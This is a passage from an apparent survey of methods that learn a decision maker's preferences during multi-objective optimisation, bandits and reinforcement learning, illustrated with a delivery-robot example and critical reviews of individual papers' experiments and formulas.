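Ungredda and Branke tested the controller on problems with two design variables and two objectives. Each objective is best at one point in a square of designs and gets worse with distance from that point. When the two points are close together, the Pareto front is narrow and nearly the same designs suit every decision maker, but when they are far apart, the right design depends heavily on the decision maker's weights. Each question or evaluation used 1 unit of a 30-unit budget, and they averaged the results over 200 runs.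 The simulated decision makers answered without error and had the Chebyshev utility that the program assumed.

On the narrowest front, about four questions were enough for the best result. Wider fronts needed more. The controller adapted its number of questions to the problem, and matched or beat the best fixed number for each of three simpler schedules:

- questions at regular intervals about random pairs
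- all the evaluations first, then questions about random pairs
- questions at regular intervals about the pairs with the highest EVOI

Choosing pairs by EVOI clearly beat choosing them at random, while the timing of questions mattered much less. With random pairs, asking questions at regular intervals was only slightly better than asking them all after the evaluations. With well-chosen pairs and the best number of questions, the regular schedule did about as well as the controller. The controller's main benefit is therefore that the designer doesn't have to know the right number of questions beforehand. The experiment covered only very simple problems in which a question and an evaluation used equal shares of the budget. A controller should be more useful when an evaluation uses far more of the budget than a question.

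In many projects, the designer cannot switch between asking and evaluating at every step. An internet company, for example, tests many versions of its service at once by showing them to different users for days or weeks. Lin and colleagues designed their method for such cases. It alternates between a set of questions, which the decision maker answers in one sitting, and a batch of evaluations.

The method keeps two separate statistical models. An outcome model predicts the outcome vector of each design, and a utility model predicts how much the decision maker would like each outcome vector. To choose the next batch, the program maximises

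E[ max{0, best utility in the new batch − best utility so far} ]

where the average covers the uncertainty in both models. Nothing in this formula divides a budget. The researchers set the number of questions and evaluations in advance.

The simulated problems had 3 to 9 objectives, and the simulated decision makers chose the worse option 10% of the time. Each run began with 16 or 32 designs spread across the possible settings. Three rounds followed, each with 25 comparisons and a batch of 8 or 16 evaluations. At the 8 to 13 seconds per answer seen in the pilot studies, the 75 comparisons would take a person 10 to 16 minutes. On the main test problems, selecting the questions by EUBO gave the highest final utility of any method except an optimiser that knew the decision maker's true utility function.

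One reason is that the program asked only about plausible outcomes, rather than searching every combination of values between each objective's minimum and maximum. The researchers helped the broader search by finding those limits from 100 million simulated designs, which no real designer could do. It still tended to do worse, because objectives are linked. If the lightest cars are never the safest, for example, a question about a car that is both reveals little about the choice the buyer will face.

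Lin and colleagues then moved all 75 comparisons to a single stage after the first batch and asked no more questions during the remaining three batches. For their own methods, the final utility did not differ significantly from the result with three stages of questions, which is useful when the decision maker is hard to reach.

By contrast, preferential Bayesian optimisation, an older approach that predicts utility directly from a design's settings, improved considerably with three stages. It learns only from comparisons between designs it has already evaluated, so if the questions stop after the first batch, later measurements cannot improve its predictions of utility. Lin and colleagues' utility model can score any new outcome vector as soon as the measurement arrives. One stage of questions is therefore enough only if the system can apply the answers to outcomes it discovers later.

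The finding also assumes that the decision maker's preferences stay the same. A real person who sees unexpectedly good results in the third batch may change their mind about what matters, and would need a chance to say so. The reported figure is the utility of the best design evaluated in the whole run, which assumes that the decision maker will pick that design from the full list at the end. That list can contain 80 designs, and the count of 75 comparisons doesn't include the work of searching it. Ungredda and Branke's controller had to identify the final design within its budget, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

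The schedule with the fewest questions is the single late question that Ungredda and colleagues tested. It works because one pick from the predicted front fixes every weight, whereas a pair comparison such as "A over C" only rules out part of the range. The program makes the Chebyshev weights inversely proportional to the shortfalls from the ideal. If someone picks (8, 6) when the ideal is (10, 10), the shortfalls are 2 for speed and 4 for care, so speed gets twice the weight of care.

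The decision maker has to be able to see the whole front, which limits the method to two or perhaps three objectives. On two of the three test problems, asking the decision maker one evaluation before the end worked about as well as asking two evaluations before the end. The budget counted only evaluations, so these experiments show that a late question is useful but not how many evaluations a designer should give up to ask it.

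Some projects don't need to split the budget. In *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*, the program asks questions in parallel with the evaluations, and each new evaluation uses what it has learned about the weights by then. If a laboratory test takes a day and the decision maker has ten free minutes, questions and tests don't compete for the same resource. The designer can then choose the best question and the best evaluation separately, without comparing their value per unit of time or money.

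That system also accepts improvement requests, in which the decision maker names the objective that most needs to improve in a given outcome. It uses a Chebyshev-type utility, the smallest of the ratios f_i / w_i, where f_i is the value of objective i. A request for more speed implies that w is above 1/2 for B = (7, 7) and above 5/6 for A = (10, 2), so even someone who cares a lot about speed may ask for more care at A. The system allows for mistakes in these answers and chooses requests by information gain, as it does for comparisons. In tests on standard problems and on tuning machine-learning models, it did better than multi-objective optimisation that ignored preferences.

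### Three kinds of action in QUIVER

Burnat's QUIVER chooses among an evaluation, a pair comparison and an indifference adjustment by taking the action with the highest gain per unit of budget. The total budget is 500 units, of which an evaluation uses 5, a comparison 1 and an adjustment 1.15. The candidate designs come from an evolutionary algorithm, which combines and alters the settings of the better designs found so far.

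Burnat compared QUIVER with versions that used only evaluations and versions that spent their whole preference budget on one type of question about random pairs. The table gives the average final regret over five runs, the standard deviation between runs, and the average number of questions QUIVER asked. DTLZ2, WFG4 and WFG9 are standard artificial problems, and WFG9 is the hardest.

| Problem | Evaluations only | Comparisons only | Adjustments only | QUIVER | QUIVER's comparisons | QUIVER's adjustments |
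|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ2, 3 objectives | 0.02 ± 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 28.8 | 7.2 |
| DTLZ2, 5 objectives | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | at most 0.02 | 31.4 | 4.6 |
| WFG4, 3 objectives | 2.43 ± 0.12 | 2.24 ± 0.13 | 2.24 ± 0.13 | 2.14 ± 0.15 | 26.6 | 9.4 |
| WFG9, 3 objectives | 3.77 ± 0.91 | 3.90 ± 1.5 | 3.90 ± 1.5 | 2.82 ± 1.4 | 23.4 | 12.6 |

Burnat concludes that QUIVER reduces regret by 25% on WFG9 and that it adapts to difficulty by using more adjustments on harder problems. The evidence for the first claim is weak, because with five runs and spreads this large, the differences on WFG9 are only a little over one standard error and could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger on WFG4, where the gap of 0.29 between QUIVER and evaluations alone is about three standard errors. The DTLZ2 results provide little evidence about elicitation, since a method that asked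 no questions also had almost no regret.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the single-question versions evaluated far fewer designs than QUIVER. According to Burnat, they asked 347 to 400 questions, which used about 400 units of the budget and left enough for only 20 evaluations, against about 92 for QUIVER. The two versions' regrets are also identical to the last digit, which suggests that both learned the weights well enough to pick the same design from the same small set. If so, they did worse than QUIVER because they had evaluated too few designs, and the type of question made no difference. A fairer test would give every version 36 questions and 92 evaluations.

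In every row, QUIVER's comparisons and adjustments add up to 36.0. The mix of questions varied with the problem, but the division of the budget between asking and evaluating did not. A constant total would be unlikely if it came from estimated values, so a fixed limit or schedule in the software may have set it. The main experiment is therefore not evidence that QUIVER can adapt how much it asks.

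The total does change in a separate experiment on fatigue, in which adjustments used more of the budget as they were repeated. Without fatigue, QUIVER asked 159 questions on DTLZ2 with three objectives, and 62% of them were adjustments. In the main experiment, it asked 36 questions on the same problem, and 20% were adjustments. Burnat does not explain the difference. At the highest level of fatigue, QUIVER still made an average of 38 adjustments, although the regret had risen from 0 to 0.14. By then one adjustment used about 7.5 units of the budget, more than an evaluation.

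One possible cause is the way QUIVER measures value. It measures the value of a question as the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights, in units of information, and the value of an evaluation as the expected rise in utility. Burnat argues that the two can be compared because both help to reduce regret, but they have different units.

If the designer has evaluated policies with outcomes (5, 8) and (6, 5), the question about them gains one bit for 1 unit of budget, even though its answer cannot affect the decision after an error-free "A over C". Training A gains 1.5 points of utility for 5 units, or 0.3 per unit, so the controller asks the question. If the engineers report all scores out of 100 instead of 10, the training gain becomes 15 points, or 3 per unit, and the controller trains A, although nothing about the robot or the person has changed. Ungredda and Branke avoid this problem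 by measuring both gains in utility.

QUIVER also undervalues evaluations. It values an evaluation by how much the new candidate's expected utility exceeds that of the best design so far, or at zero if it falls short. If B is the best design so far and has an expected utility of 7, a candidate with an expected utility of 6.9 gets a value of zero, even if its actual utility could be 9.

Burnat's theoretical case for adjustments uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer pins down an unknown quantity. For a pair comparison, the paper gives

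information = p(1 − p) × [u(A) − u(B)]² / σ²

where p is the probability of preferring A and σ is the size of the errors, equal to 1/β. The formula gives zero when the person is indifferent, and Burnat concludes that such a comparison is uninformative. But this appears to be the information about the noise level, on a logarithmic scale, and not about the weights. An answer that is equally likely to go either way reveals nothing about the noise, because it would still be equally likely to go either way if the noise doubled. It can reveal a lot about the weights.

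The information an answer gives about the weights depends on how fast the utility difference changes with them. For "A or C?" the difference is 16w − 8, so the correct formula is 16² p(1 − p) / σ². With σ = 2, this gives 16 at w = 0.5, where the person is indifferent, and 2.4 at w = 0.9. Burnat's formula gives 0 and 0.39, which reverses the order and conflicts with QUIVER's own rule of selecting pairs with p close to 0.5.

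For adjustments, the paper gives the information as 1/σ², where σ is now the error in the adjustment, and concludes that adjustments are equally informative whatever the person's preferences. But 1/σ² is the information about the size of the adjustment, not about w. In the robot example, an adjustment of speed gives about ten times as much information about w when w is 0.5 as when it is 0.9. These mistakes do not affect the experiments, because QUIVER estimates information gain by simulation, but they invalidate the paper's general argument that adjustments should be better on hard problems.

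The simulations also raise doubts about that argument. Burnat reports that the preferred type of question changes when an adjustment costs about twice as much as a comparison, which would mean that an adjustment provides about twice as much information. Yet when the two cost the same, 77% of QUIVER's questions were comparisons. The controller does respond to cost, since the share of adjustments fell from 23% at equal cost to 10% when an adjustment cost three times as much as a comparison. All the simulated decision makers had linear preferences, as QUIVER assumes, and Burnat names trials with real people as a next step.

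### When the comparisons are about outcomes

Haltia and colleagues use nearly the same rule for a different problem. In their system, EA-BO, the designer already knows the utility function, and an expert compares two designs to help predict how they will perform. In the robot example, everyone might agree that w is 0.7 while nobody knows how well a new braking system works. An experienced engineer could say which of two untested versions is likely to score higher. This answer can substitute for a test, using less of the budget but giving less precise information. EA-BO uses both answers and test results to update the same model of the outcomes.

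Each run had a budget of 150 units. An evaluation used 5 units and a comparison used 1. On a test function with six settings, EA-BO spent about 95% of the first quarter of its budget on comparisons, but only 4% of the last quarter. The comparisons quickly identified the promising region, and the precise evaluations then found the best point within it. With a single objective or a linear utility, EA-BO finished with the best result or a statistical tie for it. On one of the two problems with a Chebyshev utility, a method that used only evaluations overtook it by the end.

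The controller sensibly shifted its budget toward comparisons as each evaluation used more of it. When an evaluation used half as much of the budget as a comparison, EA-BO asked the expert nothing. It spent 3% of the budget on comparisons when the two used equal amounts, 30% when an evaluation used five times as much as a comparison, and 41% when it used twenty times as much. When the expert's answers were very noisy, the share spent on comparisons early in the run fell from 95% to 31%. At a moderate noise level, however, the final result was worse than at either lower or higher noise. Haltia and colleagues attribute this to the one-step rule, which kept choosing comparisons in the middle of the run after they had stopped being useful.

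These results don't carry over directly to learning preferences. In EA-BO, consulting the expert and testing designs are largely substitutes, since a designer can still find the best design by testing without ever asking. But tests cannot reveal unknown preference weights, so a controller that undervalues questions would do more damage in the robot example than in EA-BO.

EA-BO also treats all of the expert's mistakes as random. An engineer who always overrates heavy robots would make the same mistake in every comparison, and asking more questions would make the program more confident in that mistake. Haltia and colleagues acknowledge that an expert's mental model may differ from reality in this way, but their simulated experts compared designs using the true outcomes plus random noise.

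### Improvements that need no questions

Some evaluations do not depend on the decision maker's answers. Raising a policy from (6, 6) to (7, 7) adds 1 point of utility at every w, whereas raising A to (12, 2) helps only someone who would choose A. A search guided by a learned utility function can miss improvements like the first and recommend a design when a nearby one is better on every objective.

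Ip, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *User-Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality*, address this by adding a local search to Lin and colleagues' cycle of questions and experiments. Starting from the latest design, their program, PUB-MOBO, estimates the gradient of each objective, which shows how small changes to the settings would affect it. It then looks for a mixture of these gradients that is as close to zero as possible:

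minimise ‖α₁∇f₁ + α₂∇f₂ + …‖², where no α is negative and they add up to 1

If the minimum is zero, then to a first approximation no small change can improve all the objectives at once, and the search stops. Otherwise, the mixture gives a direction that improves every objective, and the program takes a small step that way. The search does not require the decision maker's weights.

The local search uses up evaluations because the program has to estimate the gradients from its statistical models. A search can take ten steps, each with one evaluation of the new design and another chosen to make the gradient estimate more accurate, so it can use 20 of the 100 evaluations in the budget. To limit this, the program starts a local search only when the best estimated utility has not risen in the last two rounds.

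On six test problems with 20 runs each, PUB-MOBO had lower regret than Lin and colleagues' method and ended closer to the Pareto front, for the same number of evaluations or questions. These gains depended on the extra evaluations. A version that relied only on predicted gradients did about as badly on most problems as the method without local search. A version that evaluated each new design but did nothing more to improve the gradient estimates did well on the artificial problems but poorly on the three engineering problems, which included car safety and ship design.

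The simulated decision makers gave this approach some advantage, because Ip and colleagues designed a utility function that always rewards an improvement on every objective. Someone who wants a care level of exactly 7 would not value every such improvement, so the designer would have to ask that person a question before running the local search.

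## Learning the environment and the decision maker's weights together

A robot can also learn its policy from ordinary deliveries rather than from a few resource-intensive evaluations. Each delivery is a short, noisy trial. Policy A averages (10, 2), but on a crowded morning it might score (6, 3). The agent has to estimate each policy's average outcome vector from many trials and learn from the decision maker's answers how much they value speed and care. In bandit terminology, each policy is an arm, named after the lever of a slot machine, and each trial is a pull.

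### Bandits that ask questions

*Interactive Thompson Sampling for Multi-objective Multi-armed Bandits* (Roijers, Zintgraf and Nowé, 2017) adapts two standard bandit methods to this problem. Both versions assume linear utility and learn the weights from pairwise comparisons by Bayesian logistic regression.

Utility-MAP UCB builds on the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. Under this rule, the agent adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and pulls the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms with few pulls. A common formula for rewards between 0 and 1 is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of pulls and n is the number for that arm. MAP stands for maximum a posteriori, the single most probable set of weights under the current belief. The algorithm has five steps:

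1. Pull every arm once and record its outcome vector.
2. Find the most probable weights, given the answers so far.
3. Use these weights to find the favourite, the arm with the highest estimated utility.
4. Add the bonus to each arm's estimated utility, pull the arm with the highest total, and update its average.
5. If that arm is not the favourite, ask the decision maker to compare the average outcomes of the two. Return to step 2.

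Suppose the designer divides all scores by 10, so they lie between 0 and 1. The robot has made 4 deliveries with A, 10 with B and 6 with C, and the most probable w is 0.5. B is the favourite, with an estimated utility of 0.7 against 0.6 for A. But A's bonus is 1.22 and B's is 0.77, so A has the higher total. The robot delivers with A, and the agent asks "A or B?".

The robot tried A because it had little experience with A, not because it was uncertain about w, so an agent that already knew w would still ask the question. The rule can also lead an agent to ask too few questions. When Roijers and colleagues used maximum-likelihood estimates of the weights, some early estimates gave one objective a nearly infinite weight. Differences between the arms then outweighed any bonus, so the agent always pulled the arm it estimated to be best and never asked again. A prior that makes extreme weights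 improbable prevents this.

Interactive Thompson Sampling (ITS) ties its questions more closely to uncertainty. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a belief about the average reward of each arm. Before each pull, the agent draws one plausible value per arm from this belief and pulls the arm with the highest draw. It therefore pulls an arm as often as that arm seems likely to be the best. ITS makes two such draws:

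1. Draw two plausible sets of outcome vectors, each with one vector per arm.
2. Draw two plausible sets of weights.
3. Find the best arm under the first outcomes and first weights, and the best arm under the second outcomes and second weights.
4. Pull the arm from the first draw and record the result.
5. If the two draws favour different arms, ask the decision maker to compare the sampled outcomes of those arms.

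Once the agent knows the outcomes of A, B and C, only w is uncertain. Under the uniform belief, the best option for a randomly drawn w is A with probability 3/8, B with 1/4 and C with 3/8, so two draws lead to different options 66% of the time. An error-free answer that the person prefers A to C reduces this chance to 37.5%, and an error-free answer that they prefer A to B reduces it to zero. The questions therefore stop without a separate stopping rule, although ITS never compares the value of an answer with the burden on the person.

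In the experiments, both algorithms had nearly the same cumulative regret as their ordinary counterparts, UCB and Thompson sampling, which were given the true weights from the start. Learning the weights therefore added little to the regret from learning about the arms. ITS did better than utility-MAP UCB.

ITS has one avoidable loss. Ordinary Thompson sampling pulls uncertain arms because each pull provides information about them, but a delivery with A provides no information about w. If the robot already knows the three outcomes and picks its policy by drawing w from the uniform belief, its expected utility is 6.25 per delivery. It could get 7 by using B until the decision maker answers. The loss is small when answers come at once, and grows with every delivery the robot makes while it waits.

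### Asking only about preferences

Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits for Any Utility Function*, replaced the linear weights with a Gaussian process in a method called GUTS (Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling). They tested it on five arms, three of which are on the Pareto front: (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). The simulated person's utility was 6.25 times the product of the two objectives. The middle arm is therefore worth 1 and the other two about 0.56, but no linear weights rank the middle arm first. ITS settled on the wrong arms, so its regret kept growing by about 0.44 with every pull. GUTS found the middle arm, and its regret stayed close to that of Thompson sampling with the true utility function.

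The 2018 version still draws two sets of outcome vectors, as ITS does, which can lead to pointless questions. Suppose the agent knows that w is 0.5 but is unsure how careful A is. One draw puts A at (10, 5), worth 7.5, and the other at (10, 2), worth 6. B is worth 7, so the best arm differs between the draws, and the agent asks the person to compare (10, 5) with (7, 7), although w already determines the answer. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) draw one set of outcomes and apply two sampled utility functions to it, so any disagreement comes from uncertainty about preferences.

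GUTS limits its questions in three more ways. It removes dominated arms from each draw, since monotonicity already determines those comparisons. It asks about two arms only if their recorded results differ significantly at the 1% level under Hotelling's T² test, a version of the t-test for vectors. It can also wait a fixed number of pulls between questions, to simulate a busy person. On the five-arm problem, regret was lowest without waiting. Regret and the number of questions both grew much more slowly than the number of pulls, and the significance test reduced early questions without increasing regret.

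*Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where the designer cares only about the robot's final policy. It fixes the number of pulls and the number of questions separately, whereas the budget controllers for expensive designs trade one against the other. Its program, MCBUL, uses simulation to plan when to ask. Each simulation draws a set of arms and a decision maker from the program's current beliefs, plays out the remaining pulls and questions, and checks whether the program would recommend the best arm. After many simulations, MCBUL takes the action that led to the most successes. Because each simulation runs to the end, the program can detect when a question and a later pull are valuable only together, which a one-step rule cannot. MCBUL found the best arm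 significantly more often than versions that asked at fixed intervals.

The agent doesn't need comparisons if the person rates every result. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) models an agent that sees both the outcome vector and its utility to the user after each pull. In the robot example, the agent could infer from one exact rating of 9.2 for A that w is 0.9. But real ratings are unstable, so Reymond and colleagues prefer comparisons.

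### Comparing policies in a known environment

In a Markov decision process, a policy covers a series of actions, and there are usually far too many possible policies to treat each one as an arm. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) studies the case in which the agent already knows how the environment responds. The agent can then compute the best policy for any weights, and needs to learn only the decision maker's weights.

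Their method estimates the weights from a few policies with very different outcomes. It first computes the best policy for each objective alone and asks the person to compare these until they find a favourite, which becomes the benchmark. It then adds policies whose outcome vectors point in new directions, until every achievable outcome vector is a combination of the ones it has. For each added policy, it finds the ratio between that policy's utility and the benchmark's. These ratios give a set of linear equations that determine the weights up to a common scale.

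The scale of utility is unknown, so the program must measure ratios using only comparisons. Shao and colleagues assume that the agent can always do nothing, which scores zero on every objective. Mixing the benchmark with doing nothing then scales the benchmark's utility down by any chosen factor.

Suppose w is 0.7 in the robot example. The decision maker prefers A to C, so A, with a utility of 7.6, is the benchmark. C, with a utility of 4.4, is the policy that differs most from A. The program asks whether the person would rather have C every day, or A on a certain share of days and no deliveries on the others. Each answer halves the range of possible shares.

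| Share of days with A | Utility of the mixture | Answer | Possible range of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3.80 | C | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| 3/4 | 5.70 | Mixture | 0.61 to 0.75 |
| 5/8 | 4.75 | Mixture | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| 9/16 | 4.28 | C | 0.67 to 0.71 |

After five questions, including "A or C?", the designer knows w to within 0.04. Four questions were enough to choose A, which is the best policy whenever w is above 0.625. The method is designed to estimate the weights accurately and doesn't check whether a rougher estimate would be enough to choose a policy.

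The number of comparisons grows quasilinearly with the number of objectives, or only slightly faster than in proportion. With k objectives, the program needs k − 1 comparisons to find the benchmark and must then estimate at most k − 1 ratios. If each ratio takes five comparisons, three objectives require up to 12 in total and six require up to 30. Each extra digit of precision adds a fixed number of comparisons per ratio. The program can reuse its policies for other people, because only the choice of benchmark depends on the person, and there are at most k possible benchmarks.

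The policies have to differ substantially because people cannot detect small differences. In the model, the person answers correctly when the utilities differ by more than a threshold ε, and otherwise says they are indistinguishable. Suppose the program compared A with a variant at (10, 2.3). At w = 0.7 their utilities differ by only 0.09, so the person might call them equal. The equations would then imply that care has no weight. Shao and colleagues avoid this by choosing, at each step, the policy that goes furthest in a direction the earlier ones do not cover.

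Their guarantees depend on linear utility and on a person who never makes mistakes above the threshold. Some tasks also have no natural do-nothing option that scores zero on every objective. If the environment is unknown, the agent can estimate it first and apply the method to the estimate, but errors in the estimate carry over to the policy.

### Showing a few journeys instead of a policy

A policy for a city robot might list the probability of every action at every street corner, and nobody could compare two such lists. A trajectory, the record of one run from start to finish, is easier to judge. But one run can misrepresent a policy. A policy that produces excellent and terrible runs at random might be better on average than a consistently mediocre one, and a single run of each would not show this.

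Shao and colleagues show the decision maker a small set of weighted trajectories, chosen so that the weighted average of their outcomes equals the policy's outcome vector. With k objectives, k + 1 trajectories are always enough, by Carathéodory's theorem on weighted averages of points, so a policy with two objectives needs at most three. Listing every trajectory to find them could take impossibly long, since ten states and twenty steps already allow up to 10²⁰ trajectories. Shao and colleagues give algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps.

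Under linear utility, comparing these sets gives exactly the same information as comparing whole policies, but this may not hold for real people. In an example from the paper, a drive to the airport takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. The drive averages 54 minutes, so someone with a linear utility for travel time should choose it, but many travellers with a plane to catch would take the subway. The program would wrongly attribute their dislike of risk to a preference about some other objective. Different sets of journeys can also represent the same policy, and a cautious person might accept one set and reject another.

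### Asking only when planning gets stuck

Interactive value iteration, which Weng and Zanuttini introduced in 2013, collects a person's preferences during planning. Ordinary value iteration starts with a rough value for every state and improves it in rounds. In each round, the program adds each action's immediate reward to the discounted value of the states it may lead to, and keeps the action with the highest total. The interactive version applies when the person can rank the possible rewards but cannot put numbers on them.

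Suppose a person prefers early deliveries to on-time ones, and on-time deliveries to late ones. The program sets the value of a late delivery to 0 and an early one to 1, and leaves the value r of an on-time delivery unknown. It records how many deliveries of each kind an action leads to, rather than a single total value. These counts work like an outcome vector, with the values of the deliveries as weights.

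To choose between two actions, the program first checks whether the ranking alone settles the choice. For example, one early and one on-time delivery are better than two on-time ones, whatever r is. If the ranking isn't enough, the program solves a linear program to see whether one action is better for every r that agrees with the person's earlier answers. It asks the person only if neither check settles the choice. For example, two on-time deliveries are better than one late and one early only if r is above 1/2. If the person prefers the two on-time deliveries, the program can also choose three on-time deliveries over two late and one early without asking, because 3r is at least 1.5.

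*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* shows that the original algorithm poses more questions than necessary. It compares actions one at a time, so it may pose a question about which of two actions is better just before finding a third that beats both. The improved version first lists all the actions and removes those it can rule out. It then poses the question that splits the remaining reward values most evenly, and in early rounds it allows small errors to avoid some questions. The table gives the average number of questions over 20 runs on two simulated tasks: allocating computing resources to servers and prompting a person with dementia through a daily activity such as handwashing.

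| Version | Server allocation | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 189 | 170 |
| Wait until all actions are listed | 109 | 115 |
| Also choose the order of questions | 87 | 78 |
| Also tolerate small early errors | 66 | 71 |

Even 66 questions is a lot for one person, and they are hard. The counts are averages over chance events with later rewards discounted, so the person may have to compare 0.95 early deliveries with 1.4 on-time ones. The program also treats every answer as correct and never revisits it.

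Waiting longer reduces the number of questions further. In a preliminary test on random problems with 50 states, postponing questions for three rounds reduced the number to about 25. But the program has to carry several undominated possibilities for each state from one round to the next, and their number can grow very quickly. If it waited until the end, it would compute the whole set of policies before asking anything.

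### Learning the objectives from demonstrations

All these methods assume that someone has already defined how to measure each objective. That is difficult for social norms such as helping people in trouble. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) learns such objectives from demonstrations, then uses questions to learn how much each should count.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. In the adversarial version used by MORAL, a network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the agent's, while the agent learns to imitate the demonstrator closely enough that the network can't tell them apart. The network then provides a reward function. MORAL does this separately for each demonstrator, and the designer can add a hand-written reward for the main task.

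In the second stage, the program starts with a uniform prior over the weights on these rewards. It trains the agent on the average weights for a while, has a person compare two of the agent's recent runs, updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, and continues training with the new average. It therefore trains a single policy, changing the reward weights as answers arrive, instead of a separate policy for every possible set of weights.

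MORAL picks the pair of runs for which the two possible answers are closest to equally probable. It searches only random pairs that come up during training, but nothing in the rule excludes pairs of nearly identical runs. Choosing questions by the entropy of the answer has the same weakness.

In one experiment, an agent had 75 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The hand-written reward covered only time spent at the extinguisher. MORAL learned the value of helping people from 50 demonstrations by another program. A simulated judge then compared runs, preferring the one that saved more people and using extinguisher time to break ties. After 10 questions, the agent consistently saved everyone but spent less time at the extinguisher than it could have. After 25, it came close to the best policy for that judge. These results are averages over three training runs.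 Training took six million steps, so the agent had far more experience in the environment than answers from the judge.

In a larger experiment, the agent's objectives were to deliver packages, help people, clean tiles and avoid vases. Peschl and colleagues varied the simulated preferences, and MORAL adapted the agent's behaviour to many balances among these objectives.

When demonstrators disagree, MORAL keeps a separate reward for each instead of merging them. Peschl and colleagues prove what the weights then mean. If they add up to 1 and all the rewards come from demonstrations, the best policy is the one that minimises

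Σ w_i KL(π ‖ p_i)

where p_i is the pattern of behaviour inferred from demonstrator i, π is the agent's own pattern, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

The solution is a weighted geometric average of the demonstrators' behaviour, so a demonstrator who almost never does something nearly has a veto over it. Suppose one person takes a shortcut through a park on 90% of trips and another on 1%. With equal weights, an agent free to choose either route would take the shortcut on about 23% of trips, whereas an ordinary average would give 45.5%. The designer should check that this is the compromise people want.

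The weights come from whoever answers the questions. If one of the two demonstrators answers them, the other's behaviour may have almost no influence. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that a technical method cannot determine which values an agent should have.

### Computing every policy first

The alternative is to compute a policy for every set of weights the person might have and ask about their preferences afterwards. This produces policies that nobody will use, but the designer can switch policies without training again if the person changes their mind.

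In the master's thesis *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Delft University of Technology), Zeng (2025) compared the two approaches. In the interactive method, the user picks a favourite from the current undominated policies after each round, and the program then searches only for policies that improve on it. When simulated users' preferences leaned strongly towards one objective, this method tended to reach a preferred policy sooner than one that mapped the whole front. This makes sense because most of the front is irrelevant to such a user.

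The interactive method could also get stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. The limits on the search are a likely cause. Suppose a user with w = 0.7 picks A = (10, 2) because the program has not yet found E = (9, 5). E is worth 7.8 to this user and A only 7.6, but E is slower, so a search restricted to policies at least as good as A on both objectives would never reach it. Zeng lets the user return to an older policy outside the limits, which helps only if the program found a suitable one before the limits tightened.

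Finding the whole set is also not always as hard as it sounds. In *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) calculate how many pulls an agent needs to identify the best arm or set of arms with high confidence. They assume that the agent knows the rule for comparing outcomes, including any weights, so their result concerns only the environment. For two arms and noise with a variance of 1 on each objective, the number of pulls is roughly

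(8 / distance²) × ln(1/δ)

where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong answer. The distance runs from the true difference between the arms' outcome vectors to the nearest difference that would change the answer.

A minus B is (3, −5). To show that neither dominates the other, the agent has to rule out that A's advantage in speed is really zero, a distance of 3, so the first factor is 0.89. To show that A is better at w = 0.9, it has to rule out a smaller distance of 2.43, and the factor is 1.36. Showing that both belong on the front therefore takes about a third fewer pulls than finding the better one at w = 0.9. At w = 0.5, where A and B have nearly equal utility, it takes less than a quarter as many pulls as finding the better one.

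The comparison reverses when two arms nearly tie on one objective. If the outcomes are (7, 7) and (6, 6.9), the agent needs a factor of about 13 to establish that the first is better at w = 0.5. It needs a factor of 800 to confirm that the first dominates, because it has to be sure of the 0.1 difference in care. A large set of candidates will usually contain many such near-ties, and a designer who insists on the exact front has to resolve them all.

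More objectives make identification easier when several measurements would all have to be wrong to change the answer. With equal weights, comparing (7, 7) with (6, 6) takes half as many pulls as comparing them on speed alone, because both objectives favour the same arm. When two objectives favour different arms, neither the linear nor the Pareto problem can be easier than the easier of the two single-objective problems. The benefit is therefore smallest when objectives conflict, which is when designers need preference elicitation. Xue and colleagues also applied their formulas to ratings of language models on five criteria. For most pairs of models, the Pareto and linear problems were harder than the easiest single-criterion problem.

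Computing the set first is better when simulation takes little computation, the objectives are few, and several people with different preferences will choose from the same set. The Amsterdam traffic project fits these conditions because the computer could simulate all 256 settings before the experts spent a few minutes answering questions. Learning interactively is better when trials require substantial resources or already affect people. Roijers and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns where to station ambulances while they remain in service. If the agent first mapped every trade-off, it would send out real ambulances under strategies the city would never choose.

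The number of objectives also matters, because a Pareto front with many objectives is hard to cover. In Huber and colleagues' experiments, asking during optimisation did best on every problem except the one with three objectives. But if the environment is known and utility is linear, the designer doesn't need the whole front or any new trials. With k objectives, Shao and colleagues' method computes about k² policies, uses at most k of them to estimate the weights, and then computes the single policy that fits the answers.

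## Choosing comparisons when the reward itself is learned

For some tasks, nobody can list the objectives. A designer who wants a robot to hand over parcels politely may not know what to measure, although most people could watch two handovers and say which was better. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead fits a reward function directly to comparisons of behaviour. When people make the comparisons, researchers usually call it reinforcement learning from human feedback.

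The program repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores the resulting trajectories.
2. The program picks pairs of short segments from the stored trajectories, and the decision maker says which segment in each pair is better.
3. The program fits a reward model, usually a neural network that predicts a reward for each state and action, to all the answers so far.
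4. The agent trains on the predicted rewards to improve its policy.

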